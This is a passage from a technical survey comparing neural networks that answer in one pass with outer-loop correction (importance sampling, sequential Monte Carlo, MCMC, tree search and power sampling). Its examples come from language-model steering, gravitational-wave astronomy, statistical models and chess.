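| (empty) | 1/8 | 1/2 × (1/4) / (1/8) = 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 × (1/2) / (1/4) = 1 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 / (1/2) = 1 |
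| any string with a 0 | 0 | never arises |

The twisted proposal writes "111" every time.

If the string is instead 20 bits long and there is no twist, each particle has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of being all ones. With 1,000 particles, the chance that any of them is a solution is about 0.1%. Resampling doesn't help, because the particles all have equal weights until the final bit, and by then they have almost certainly all failed.

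The loop can also check each prefix and give zero weight to any string that contains a 0, while still proposing bits with a fair coin. At each step about half the particles fail, and the loop replaces them with copies of the others. The search fails only if every particle draws a 0 at the same step. Otherwise, the final population consists entirely of solutions. With 1,000 particles, the chance that all of them draw a 0 is about 1 in 2^1000 at each step, and even ten particles succeed 98% of the time.

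The check works so well because it is the optimal twist up to a constant. All surviving strings at a given step have the same chance of success, so the loop doesn't need to compute that chance. Most problems lack this property. If the only requirement were that the 20 bits contain an even number of ones, every prefix shorter than 20 bits would have an expected score of exactly 1/2, and checking prefixes would give no information. Sampling would still be easy, since half of all strings qualify. It is hard when success is rare and prefixes differ in their chances of success, but no simple check can identify the better ones.

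### Steering language models with written checks

A language model can serve as the proposal network without modification, because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives an exact probability for each. A program can then compute the final score, for instance by checking whether the text is valid code.

Many systems enforce a grammar by blocking any next token that would make a valid ending impossible. This guarantees valid output but distorts the probabilities. Suppose a model writes three fair bits, and the valid strings are "000" and the four strings that start with 1. Each of these five strings should have probability 1/5. A system that only blocks dead ends will start with 0 half the time and then has to write "000", so it produces that string with probability 1/2.

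Importance weights fix this. At each step, the weight is multiplied by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. The final weight is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "000" and 1 for the other strings. The weighted share of "000" is then (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5.

Loula and colleagues combined this correction with SMC on four tasks. They put cheap checks, such as a grammar, into the proposal, and used expensive ones to reweight partial outputs. The expensive checks ran unfinished Python programs on a test case, simulated plans, looked up the columns of a database, and validated partial molecules. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the Python and an 8-billion-parameter one did the other tasks. These are the scores with ten particles, which measure accuracy except for molecules, where they measure resemblance to known drugs:

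| Task | Model alone | Grammar only, no weights | All checks, importance sampling | All checks, SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing planning goals | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Python for data science | 0.213 | not used | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries in SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, importance sampling and SMC, because they used the same checks and differ only in that SMC resampled along the way. Resampling helped a lot on three tasks and not at all on SQL. The language model alone scored lower partly because it had no access to the simulator or the test runs.

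Adding particles to importance sampling did not make up for its lack of resampling. On molecules, importance sampling scored 0.411 with five particles and 0.389 with 50, while SMC scored 0.552 with five. On planning goals, SMC with ten particles slightly outscored importance sampling with 50. Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's output was to the target distribution on one typical problem per task. Methods without the weight correction were further from the target on all four problems, which supports their view that the higher scores came from better inference and not just more filtering.

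McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the same approach to chatbots for language learners. They wanted a small model to use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A short program rewards a partial sentence once "enjoy" appears, and a stricter one parses the finished sentence. The first program is a hand-written twist. It is crude because "enjoy" could lead to "enjoy music", but the final parse corrects for that.

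With detailed prompts, a model with half a billion parameters produced the right construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. The previous best result, from a model 140 times larger, was 96%. In a harder test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to produce up to six constructions at once, and its average score rose from 49% with one particle to 78% with 32. An earlier method that steered the same model with trained classifiers averaged 69%. Another language model graded most of these outputs, and human raters broadly agreed with its grades on a sample.

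These written checks fit the safety reason for using an outer loop, but they work only when someone can write a program that recognises a promising start, which nobody can do for many goals.

### Learning the twist

Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced a way to learn twists for language models in 2024, which they called contrastive twist learning. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) describe it in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. A neural network ψ reads the text so far, and training minimises the KL divergence from the true target to the twisted one at every position. Each update does two things:

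- It raises ψ on the beginnings of texts drawn from the target.
- It lowers ψ on beginnings drawn from the current twisted distribution.

The two effects balance when the distributions match. Since exact target samples are usually unavailable, the method approximates them with weighted samples from its own SMC runs.

This is a problem when good outputs are rare, because early runs find almost none to learn from. Kim and colleagues studied this by steering a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories towards toxic text, which it almost never writes. They scored each story by raising a toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power. Rejection sampling, which draws whole stories and keeps each one with probability equal to its score, kept only 0.06% of them.

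To fix this, they fine-tuned the language model on the output of SMC, learned a new twist for the updated model, and repeated. Fine-tuning changes p(x), so they multiplied the score by the ratio of the old model's probability to the new one's to keep the target unchanged. They used 100 particles in training and 50 in testing. Over two rounds, the toxicity of the samples moved towards that of the target, and the results beat two standard fine-tuning methods, DPO and GRPO. The KL divergence from the target to the twisted proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round, but only to 7.02 in the second.

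Those divergences are less impressive than the samples. The acceptance rate of 0.06% is an estimate of Z, and the average toxicity of target stories was 0.913. These figures imply that the divergence from the target to the *original* language model is at most 10 × ln 0.913 − ln 0.0006, or about 6.5 nats. If Kim and colleagues also used natural logarithms, their final proposal was further from the target than the model they started with. It may still have written toxic stories much more often, because this divergence is large mainly when a proposal gives too little probability to some kinds of target story. But such a proposal is narrower than the target, and 50 particles are unlikely to make up for the kinds of story it misses.

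Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues use a learned proposal to find a language model's rare bad outputs during training, so that training can make them even rarer. Like Paige and Wood, they chose the KL direction that penalises omissions to get broad coverage, in this case of as many kinds of bad output as possible.

### Estimating the twist by looking ahead

The loop can also estimate a twist without training, by having the base model finish a partial candidate a few times and averaging the scores. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics, programming and science questions. Its loop carries 16 particles and scores each partial answer with a reward model or, for programs, with unit tests. After resampling, it proposes a new final block of text for each low-scoring duplicate. It then writes two short continuations of the old version and two of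 the new one, and uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to choose between the two versions.

The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved on three benchmarks.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.498 | 0.329 | 0.278 |
| SMC without look-ahead | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.323 |
| SMC with look-ahead | 0.790 | 0.878 | 0.384 |

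On HumanEval, unit tests also decide the final score, so the first row is a weak baseline. The second row had the same reward and the same number of particles as the third. The gap between them is 6 to 9 percentage points, but it combines two changes, because the simpler version left out the Metropolis–Hastings step as well as the look-ahead. (Power-SMC, another recent method, uses no reward at all and favours text that the model already considers likely.)

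Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, look ahead at every step as a diffusion language model generates text. The model starts from fully masked text and fills it in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right, so a partial candidate is a partly masked text. To estimate its twist, they have the model guess the complete text several times and average the exponentiated rewards of those guesses.

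Their *nested* SMC then runs a small importance sampler inside each particle:

1. Draw M possible next states from the diffusion model.
2. Weight each by its twist divided by the twist of the current state.
3. Pick one in proportion to these weights.
4. Use the average of the M weights as the particle's own weight.

Choosing higher-weighted options more often approximates the optimal proposal q*, and averaging the options' weights makes the particle's weight less noisy. A second, fully adapted version uses those averages to resample the parents before choosing their next states, so a promising parent can have several different children instead of several identical copies.

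The division in the second step is easy to get wrong. An earlier tutorial by Uehara and colleagues used the new twist without dividing by the old one. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues show that this samples from the wrong distribution no matter how many particles are used, and in their tests the rewards did not rise during generation. SMC's guarantee still holds when the twist is estimated imperfectly, but not when the weights are computed incorrectly.

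They tested the corrected methods on generating toxic text and generating fluent text, using four particles, eight inner candidates and four guesses per twist. The baselines were best-of-n, which picks the best of several complete texts, and ordinary SMC, which uses the diffusion model alone as its proposal. For fluency they measured *perplexity*, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better.

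| Method | Share of texts rated toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 0.003 | 85.3 |
| Best-of-n | 0.022 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary SMC | 0.25 | 49.0 |
| Nested SMC | 0.39 | 42.3 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 0.40 | 42.9 |

Each setting produced 150 texts from one small model, so the difference between the two nested versions could easily be noise. Nesting clearly helped, but doubling the number of particles helped more, raising ordinary SMC from 0.25 to 0.57. With eight particles, nested SMC reached 0.70.

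The classifier that steered the sampler also produced these toxicity ratings. It rated 70% of the texts from the eight-particle nested sampler as toxic, while a second classifier, not used for steering, rated 56% as toxic. The two classifiers may just have different thresholds, but some of the difference could arise because the sampler favors texts that the first classifier wrongly rates as toxic, an error that SMC does not correct.

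## What does the outer loop cost in computation and accuracy?

An outer loop needs extra computation on every query, because it must call the network and evaluate the score for each candidate. In practice, it also always stops early, which leaves an error. A network that answers in a single pass avoids both problems but has an error of its own, which more computing time doesn't reduce.

### Errors that shrink and errors that don't

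The poorly trained wet-grass network estimates the probability of rain as 0.20, when the correct value is 0.49. Drawing more samples from it reduces the random error but leaves the estimate near 0.20. Importance weights move the estimate to 0.49, with a random error of about 0.66/√n after n draws, or 0.07 for 100 draws and 0.007 for 10,000. Even a few dozen weighted draws therefore give a better estimate than the network alone.

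Now suppose a better network gives 0.48, an error of 0.012. Its proposals are so close to the target that the weights are nearly equal, and the loop's random error after n draws is about 0.5/√n, which stays above 0.012 until n reaches about 1,700. A loop that stopped after 100 draws would typically be off by 0.05, so correcting a good network with too few draws makes its answer worse.

### How many draws a proposal needs

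Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence from the target p to the proposal q, KL(p ‖ q), in nats.

| Divergence | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 3 nats | 20 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 20 nats | 500 million |

D is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over candidates drawn from the target. If the log ratio is usually close to this average, a typical target candidate is about e^D times as probable under the target as under the proposal. Such candidates account for nearly all of the target's probability but only about e^−D of the proposal's, so the loop needs about e^D draws before it is likely to produce one.

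With far fewer draws, the loop can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the loop estimates the probability that a candidate's ratio is well below e^D. Under the target, that probability is close to 0, but a loop that has drawn too few candidates has probably seen only low ratios, so its estimate will be 1.

The estimate is rough because the log ratio varies. If it typically varies by s nats around its average, the number of draws needed can be anywhere from about e^(D−s) to e^(D+s). In the earlier two-region example, the network proposes half of the target only once in 1,000 draws. D is just 2.8 nats, which suggests 16 draws, but 16 draws would almost certainly miss that half. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate with an exact condition, which is that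 the number of draws must be much larger than p/q at nearly every candidate from the target. In the half that the network rarely proposes, p/q is 500, so the loop needs many more than 500 draws.

Metropolis–Hastings with independent proposals doesn't avoid this. Its worst-case convergence time is proportional to M, the largest value of p/q, and M is at least e^D because a maximum can't be smaller than an average.

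### Why the gap grows with the size of the problem

When a candidate has many independent parts, their divergences add up. The wet-grass network is 0.24 nats from the posterior for a single day. With the same error each day, the gap over 20 days is 4.9 nats, which requires about 130 draws, give or take a factor of 30. Over 200 days it is 49 nats, which requires about 10^21 draws.

(The effective sample size is more pessimistic about the 20 days, at one effective draw in about 35,000. It depends on the variance of the weights, which a few extreme candidates can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a variance calculation often demands far more draws than the estimate needs.)

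In lattice physics, the sites of the grid play the same role as the days. If a flow's error per site stayed constant, a network 1 nat from its target on a 6 × 6 grid would be 5.4 nats away on a 14 × 14 grid, and the number of draws needed would rise from about 3 to about 230. Albergo and colleagues kept acceptance rates steady across those sizes by training longer on the larger grids, which added computation in training instead of at run time.

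*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds that the loop requires a larger sample to update a prior on new observations when the observations are less noisy or the prior is broader. In both cases the posterior occupies a smaller part of the space that the proposals cover.

A large problem can still have a small gap. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider staircase paths between opposite corners of an n × n grid. The proposal flips a coin at each step to go up or right until the path hits an edge, after which the route is forced. For n = 1,000 there are about 10^600 paths, but the loop needs only about 14 draws, because the proposal's errors all come from the last stretch near the edge and don't accumulate.

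If errors accumulate, the loop can correct them in stages. Sequential Monte Carlo does this when a candidate has a natural order. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, which moves from the proposal to the target through a series of intermediate distributions to keep the gap between successive distributions small. Each stage requires more evaluations of the score.

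### Colliding black holes

Gravitational-wave astronomy provides some of the best measurements of how much computation the outer loop requires and how it affects accuracy. Detectors such as LIGO record faint gravitational waves from colliding black holes, and astronomers infer the masses, spins, distance and sky position of the source. For any proposed values, they can predict the signal from physics and compute the likelihood with a noise model, so a loop can score candidates without a learned scoring model.

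The usual classical methods are MCMC and nested sampling. Nested sampling keeps a set of candidate points, discards the worst-fitting one, and replaces it with a better-fitting one. According to *Leveraging rapid parameter estimates for efficient gravitational-wave Bayesian inference via posterior repartitioning* (2026), a single analysis often takes hours to days on a computing cluster.

In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) combined importance sampling with DINGO, a normalizing flow they trained on simulated signals. For two real events, they measured how far each method's results were from those of a standard MCMC code, reporting average Jensen–Shannon divergences (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) in thousandths of a nat.

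| Event | Network alone | Network with weights | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| GW151012 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The corrected network agreed with MCMC better than a second classical method did. The uncorrected network was accurate on the first event but noticeably off on the second, mainly in its mass estimate.

Dax and colleagues then analysed 42 events with two signal models and reported the *sample efficiency*, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws. The median was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one, about a hundred times better than standard samplers often achieve. In the limit of many draws, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/efficiency), so if these measurements are accurate, the typical divergences were at most 2.2 and 3.1 nats, small enough for a loop to correct without too much computation.

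The analysis of each event used 100,000 draws and ran on one GPU and 64 CPU cores. It took less than an hour with the faster signal model and about ten hours with the slower one, for which a classical sampler would have needed several months. Most of the time was spent simulating signals to score the draws. The network's uncorrected answer was typically available in under a minute. A later version of DINGO, described in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025), produces its first samples within five seconds and completes the full analysis in five to ten minutes.

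The method works less well on very strong signals. Spadaro, Gair and colleagues (2026) adapted DINGO to LISA, a planned space-based detector, in *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA*. They drew 20,000 candidates for each of three simulated signals.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Sample efficiency | Effective draws |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | 50% | 10,000 |
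| 500 | 12% | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 10 |

A stronger signal constrains the source more tightly, so its posterior is narrower. Training minimizes KL(p ‖ q), which tends to make the network's proposals too broad. This does little harm when the posterior is also fairly broad, but for the strongest signal nearly every draw missed the region where the posterior was concentrated. Longer training made little difference.

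Drawing and weighting the 20,000 candidates took less than 20 seconds. Nested sampling took from ten days for the weakest signal to 40 days for the strongest. Spadaro and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison overstates the network's speed advantage, because they ran nested sampling without acceleration and other groups have cut similar analyses to tens of minutes. *Parallel Nested Slice Sampling for Gravitational Wave Parameter Estimation* (2025), for instance, runs nested sampling on a single GPU.

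At an efficiency of 0.05%, 10,000 effective draws for the strongest signal would require about 20 million candidates, or roughly three to five hours at the same speed. If the accelerated samplers perform as well on this signal, they would be faster than the corrected network. For the two weaker signals, the network would still be much faster once trained, though training took about ten days.

### Everyday statistical models

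Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, built a network (AFIN) that handles many statistical models. It takes the data and a description of the prior and likelihood, and returns a Gaussian approximation to the posterior in about 15 milliseconds. They trained it for less than a day on simulated problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations.

On 12 real datasets, Ko and Domke added as many as 500 million weighted draws. This took two to ten seconds and gave a lower error than every alternative at its largest budget, including NUTS, a widely used gradient-based MCMC sampler. But on simulated problems with 16 unknowns and very few observations, NUTS was more accurate given enough time. The timings also come from different hardware, since AFIN ran on a GPU and NUTS on a single processor core, which was faster for NUTS in preliminary tests.

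Whether a given gap is manageable depends heavily on how long it takes to score each draw. A gap of 20 nats requires about five hundred million draws. Here, that many took seconds, because these likelihoods are simple formulas that a GPU can evaluate in parallel. With the slower signal model of Dax and colleagues, at 100,000 draws in ten hours, they would take nearly six years.

The loop can also replace some training. Ko and Domke adapted AFIN to a new type of likelihood in two ways. Training only a small added component took about five GPU-hours, and retraining the whole network took about eight. Full retraining gave more accurate direct answers, with an error of 0.046 compared with 0.059. After 4,096 weighted draws, both versions had an error of 0.030.

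*Prior-data fitted networks*, a different kind of amortized model, learn from synthetic datasets to predict the labels in a new table of data in one pass. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared one with a large MCMC reference of 24 chains per task. In an earlier comparison, the MCMC reference had performed worse than the network, so it couldn't be used to measure how much accuracy the network was losing. The stronger reference performed slightly better than the network.

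Most of the remaining gap was in settings that were rare in training. A network trained on uniformly drawn dataset sizes did worst on small datasets, while one trained mostly on small datasets did worst on large ones. Hülskamp and colleagues also found signs that part of the error persists in larger models, since separately trained copies still disagreed.

This study divides a deployed network's total error into three parts. *Amortization error* is the gap between the network and the exact Bayesian answer, *context error* comes from having limited data, and *prior error* comes from training on the wrong kinds of task. An outer loop with the same prior can remove only the amortization error. If that is already small, as it is here, better data or a better prior may reduce the total error more than a sampler would.

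*From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural network with MCMC, including training time, on estimating three connection probabilities from a graph of 30 nodes. Training took 38.85 minutes, after which the network analysed 500 graphs in 0.92 seconds. MCMC took 33.43 minutes for the same 500, or about four seconds each. At those rates, the network starts to save time after about 580 graphs.

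The two methods gave similar estimates of the three probabilities, with similar uncertainty. But when Jedhoff and colleagues checked the log-likelihood, which depends on all three, only MCMC was well calibrated. A network can estimate each quantity correctly and still get the relationship between them slightly wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Amortized answers can become overconfident outside the training range, and users can't tell this from the direct answer alone. Within that range, AFIN's 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time. This fell to 57% with 384 to 1,024 observations (the training maximum was 256) and to 74% with 24 to 64 unknowns (the training maximum was 16).

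Ko and Domke also tested how well the correction works outside the training range. The table shows the distance from a long reference run of NUTS, where lower is better, and the time per problem.

| What exceeded the training range | AFIN alone | AFIN with 50,000 weighted draws | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.027 (0.02 s) | 0.0013 (0.25 s) | 0.0025 (95 s) |
| Unknowns | 0.031 (0.02 s) | 0.024 (0.24 s) | 0.012 (308 s) |
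| Both | 0.040 (0.10 s) | 0.0039 (0.45 s) | 0.0052 (157 s) |

With extra observations, AFIN's proposals were still close enough for the loop to repair. With extra unknowns, the loop helped only a little, and it *raised* the average error in the covariances from 0.23 to 0.32, though the six runs varied a lot. NUTS doesn't depend on the training range and was the most accurate there. (Ko and Domke used the slower of two NUTS implementations for this test, so the time differences are probably exaggerated.)

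The LISA network had a similar weakness. The strongest signal came from a source lighter than about 96% of those in training. When Spadaro and colleagues gave the source a more common mass and kept the signal equally strong, the efficiency rose from 0.05% to 1.5%. This is still far below the 12% for the moderate signal, so the unusual mass explains only part of the low efficiency.

Weighting at least gives the user some warning of such failures, because the efficiency drops. When Dax and colleagues ran DINGO on data that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal, the efficiency fell to about 0.001%. It was about 0.01% on inputs they had deliberately corrupted to mislead the network. With 100,000 draws, that leaves about one effective draw in the first case and ten in the second, which is too few for a useful answer.

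Even a perfect correction only gives the posterior under the assumed model. If the noise model doesn't allow for bursts, a burst will affect the exact posterior as if it came from black holes, and more draws won't fix the error.

### When the correction is unavailable

Both importance sampling and Metropolis–Hastings need a score for each candidate, which can't be computed for many scientific simulators. In the main version of the graph problem, Jedhoff and colleagues' simulator first draws connections at random, then revisits unconnected pairs that share a neighbour and connects some of them. The finished graph doesn't show which connections came from which round, so its likelihood is a sum over every possible first round. A graph with 200 connections could have up to 2^200 of these. A network can still learn from the simulator's output, because running the simulator forwards is easy, but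 a loop has no usable likelihood to score candidates with. To make a comparison with MCMC possible, Jedhoff and colleagues removed the second round.

Spadaro and colleagues point out that a network could learn about gaps and bursts in the data from simulated examples, without an explicit likelihood for them. Importance sampling would require that likelihood. An exact correction based on a simplified noise model may be less useful than an uncorrected network trained on realistic noise.

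A missing proposal density is easier to deal with. The 2022 version of DINGO gets its quick, uncorrected answers from an iterative procedure that doesn't provide each sample's probability density. As a general remedy, Dax and colleagues describe fitting a second flow to the samples and using it as the proposal. They also found that DINGO often failed to learn the phase of the wave, so they stopped using the network to infer it. Instead, for each draw, they calculated the phase's distribution from the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 values.

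When no likelihood is available, averaging several networks is a partial substitute. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averages of separately trained networks consistently predicted better than the individual networks did on average. But averaging only removes errors that differ between networks, so a mistake they all learned will remain.

For open-ended questions, such as those Scientist AI is meant to answer, a learned estimator has to replace the missing likelihood, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the estimator's errors.

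### Which option to buy

Training a network saves computation if it will answer enough similar queries, and the number needed depends on how fast the classical alternative is. A network that takes ten days to train breaks even after one LISA signal if nested sampling takes ten to 40 days per signal, but only after about 480 signals if an accelerated sampler takes half an hour. If the score is quick to compute, there is little reason to omit the correction, provided the loop makes enough draws to improve on the network. If it is slow, the user can act on the network's answer first and correct it later, as astronomers might when they need to point a telescope before a flash fades.

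For a few high-stakes queries, it rarely makes sense to train a network from scratch, and a long classical run is the natural choice. If a suitable network already exists, a user can devote most of the available computation to correcting its answer, then compare the result with a different method. Dax and colleagues did this for GW151012. They fitted a second flow to the output of nested sampling, used it as the proposal, and estimated log P(e) again. The two estimates were −16412.88 and −16412.89. They note that the test isn't fully independent, but the close agreement makes a large error in either estimate less likely.

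A network alone is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. If the likelihood is available, weighting a small number of draws is a first test that takes little computation, and a very low efficiency is a reason to switch to a classical sampler. The network's draws may still be useful as starting points. Even for the strongest LISA signal, where only ten of 20,000 draws were effective, the network had narrowed the range of possible sources by a factor of about 10^13. On a very unfamiliar input, it may have narrowed the range to the wrong region, so some chains should start elsewhere.

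## How does explicit search compare with search trained into the network?

Alternatives to an outer loop include a network that answers in one pass and a network trained to search on its own, either in the text it writes or in its internal state. For board games and mathematical reasoning, researchers have built both outer-loop search and trained-in search around the same models, which allows some comparison, though seldom with equal computation.

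### Two ways to search a chess position

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model only on board games and then added search in two ways. In *external search*, a program explores possible continuations and calls the model to judge them. In *internal search*, the model itself writes a search tree as text within a single call.

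Both kinds of search start from a model with 2.7 billion parameters. It reads a chess position as text and writes a list of legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. It learned from estimates made by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. It also learned to write the position that follows from a move, so it can stand in for the rules of the game.

The external version uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind AlphaGo. The code builds a tree with the current position at its root and repeats a cycle called a simulation:

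1. **Select.** Starting at the root, follow the move with the highest selection score until you reach a position that the model has not evaluated.
2. **Evaluate.** Ask the model for the legal moves there and their values, and add those moves to the tree as new branches.
3. **Back up.** Use the new value to update the average for every move on the path from the root.

After a fixed number of simulations, the code chooses a move from the statistics at the root. In the standard form of the selection rule,

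score(move) = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's prior probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 10 simulations. It has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.7, and move B twice, with an average of 0.55 and a prior of 0.3. The scores are about 0.75 for A and 0.87 for B, so the next simulation tries B. As n grows, a move's score depends less on the network's prior and more on the move's average value.

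Schultz and colleagues computed the prior from the model's own move values and mixed in a small uniform probability, so that every legal move has a nonzero prior probability. This is the same precaution as mixing a broad distribution into a Metropolis–Hastings proposal. But tree search looks for the best move instead of sampling from a target distribution, and it has no acceptance rule to correct for the network's errors. It improves on the network's first estimate by combining it with many estimates of later positions, so it can't correct an error that all of those estimates share.

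In chess, the model supplied the legal moves and the resulting positions, so the code did not use the rules of the game. This worked because the model made few mistakes. On randomly generated boards that never occur in normal play, it wrote the correct next position 99.6% of the time. A parser excluded badly formatted output from the search.

The table shows playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%.

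| Player | Chess Elo |
|---|---|
| Tree search with random play instead of the network, 100 simulations | 805 |
| Network without search | 2923 |
| Network with 100 simulations | 2988 |
| Network with 500 simulations | 3131 |
| Network with 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, level 20 | 3474 |

Most of the strength comes from the network. Adding 2,000 simulations raises its rating by 286 points, while the same kind of search without the network plays like a beginner. The absolute ratings are doubtful because Schultz and colleagues tied them to published ratings for very fast games, which they warn the searching versions are too slow to play. The ranking within their tournament doesn't depend on that conversion. On the tournament's own scale, the version with 2,000 simulations led the network without search by 340 points, an expected score of about 88%. Search helped more in Connect Four,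 where only 100 simulations added at least 244 points.

To train the internal version, they took positions that Stockfish had evaluated, expanded the top five moves into trees up to three moves deep, and wrote the trees out as text. The prompt specifies the depth and the number of moves to try at each position. The fine-tuned model then does the following in one continuous output:

1. It lists the moves in the current position with their values.
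2. It picks a promising move, writes the resulting position, and evaluates that, going deeper if the prompt asks for it.
3. It carries the values back up the tree, on the assumption that each player chooses the best move available.
4. It names its final choice.

In one example, the model's immediate evaluation favoured a move to d6. After writing out three lines one move deeper, the model switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

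Schultz and colleagues varied the internal search up to four moves per position and a depth of two, and playing strength rose with the number of tokens. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. (That figure concerns the shape only. It doesn't test whether the values in the tree are right, or whether the final move depends on them.)

These results don't show which design is stronger for the same computation. The largest internal search covers at most 21 positions (the root, four replies and sixteen positions after those), whereas the smallest external search runs 100 simulations. Schultz and colleagues also stopped the internal-search games once either side had a twelve-pawn advantage, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. That is sensible for measuring the search, but it means the score doesn't reflect this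 weakness.

External and internal search also differ in ways that don't depend on the ratings. A user can extend the external search from 100 simulations to 2,000 by changing one number. Internal search has to fit in the model's context window, and is most reliable on trees like those in training. During training, the network also needed finished trees to imitate, which an explicit search had to produce first. This is *distillation into the network*, which means training a network to reproduce what an outer loop reaches only after many steps.

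### Sharpening a language model without training it

Reasoning benchmarks allow a closer comparison. The usual way to train search into a network on these tasks is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, compares several attempts at each problem.

Reinforcement learning can put more iteration into the model's text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest. The average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, and the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look at an earlier step, went from 0.3 to 5.7 appearances per answer.

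One theory is that reinforcement learning teaches few new skills and mainly *sharpens* the model, by concentrating probability on answers that were already fairly likely. If so, a sampler should be able to do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea with *power sampling*, which draws complete answers x from the target

π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, α is greater than 1, and Z is the normalising constant. They used α = 4, which turns a preference of 2 to 1 into one of 16 to 1. The method needs no reward and no answer checker.

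Language models already have a sharpening control, the *temperature*. A temperature of 1/4 raises each next-token probability to the fourth power, but one token at a time, without regard to what follows. To adapt an example of Karan and Du's, suppose an answer can start with A, which has probability 0.4 and leads to a single ending, or with B, which has probability 0.6 and leads to three equally likely endings. The complete answers then have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. At temperature 1/4, A has weight 0.4⁴ and B has weight 0.6⁴, so the answer starts with B 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power instead, which gives B a weight of only 3 × 0.2⁴, so the answer starts with A 84% of the time. Sampling from the power target therefore requires some form of look-ahead.

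Karan and Du's outer loop does this by revising what the model has written:

1. Generate the next block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far, and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Use the Metropolis–Hastings rule to keep either the new version or the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

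The loop can compute the proposal probabilities in both directions because the two versions share a beginning and the model gives an exact probability for every token after it. With N revisions per block of B tokens, an answer of T tokens requires generating about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as usual. For the reported average of 679 tokens per mathematics answer, that is 8.84 times as many.

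They compared power sampling with GRPO models that had trained on mathematics problems. The figures are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model and benchmark | Model alone | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
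| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

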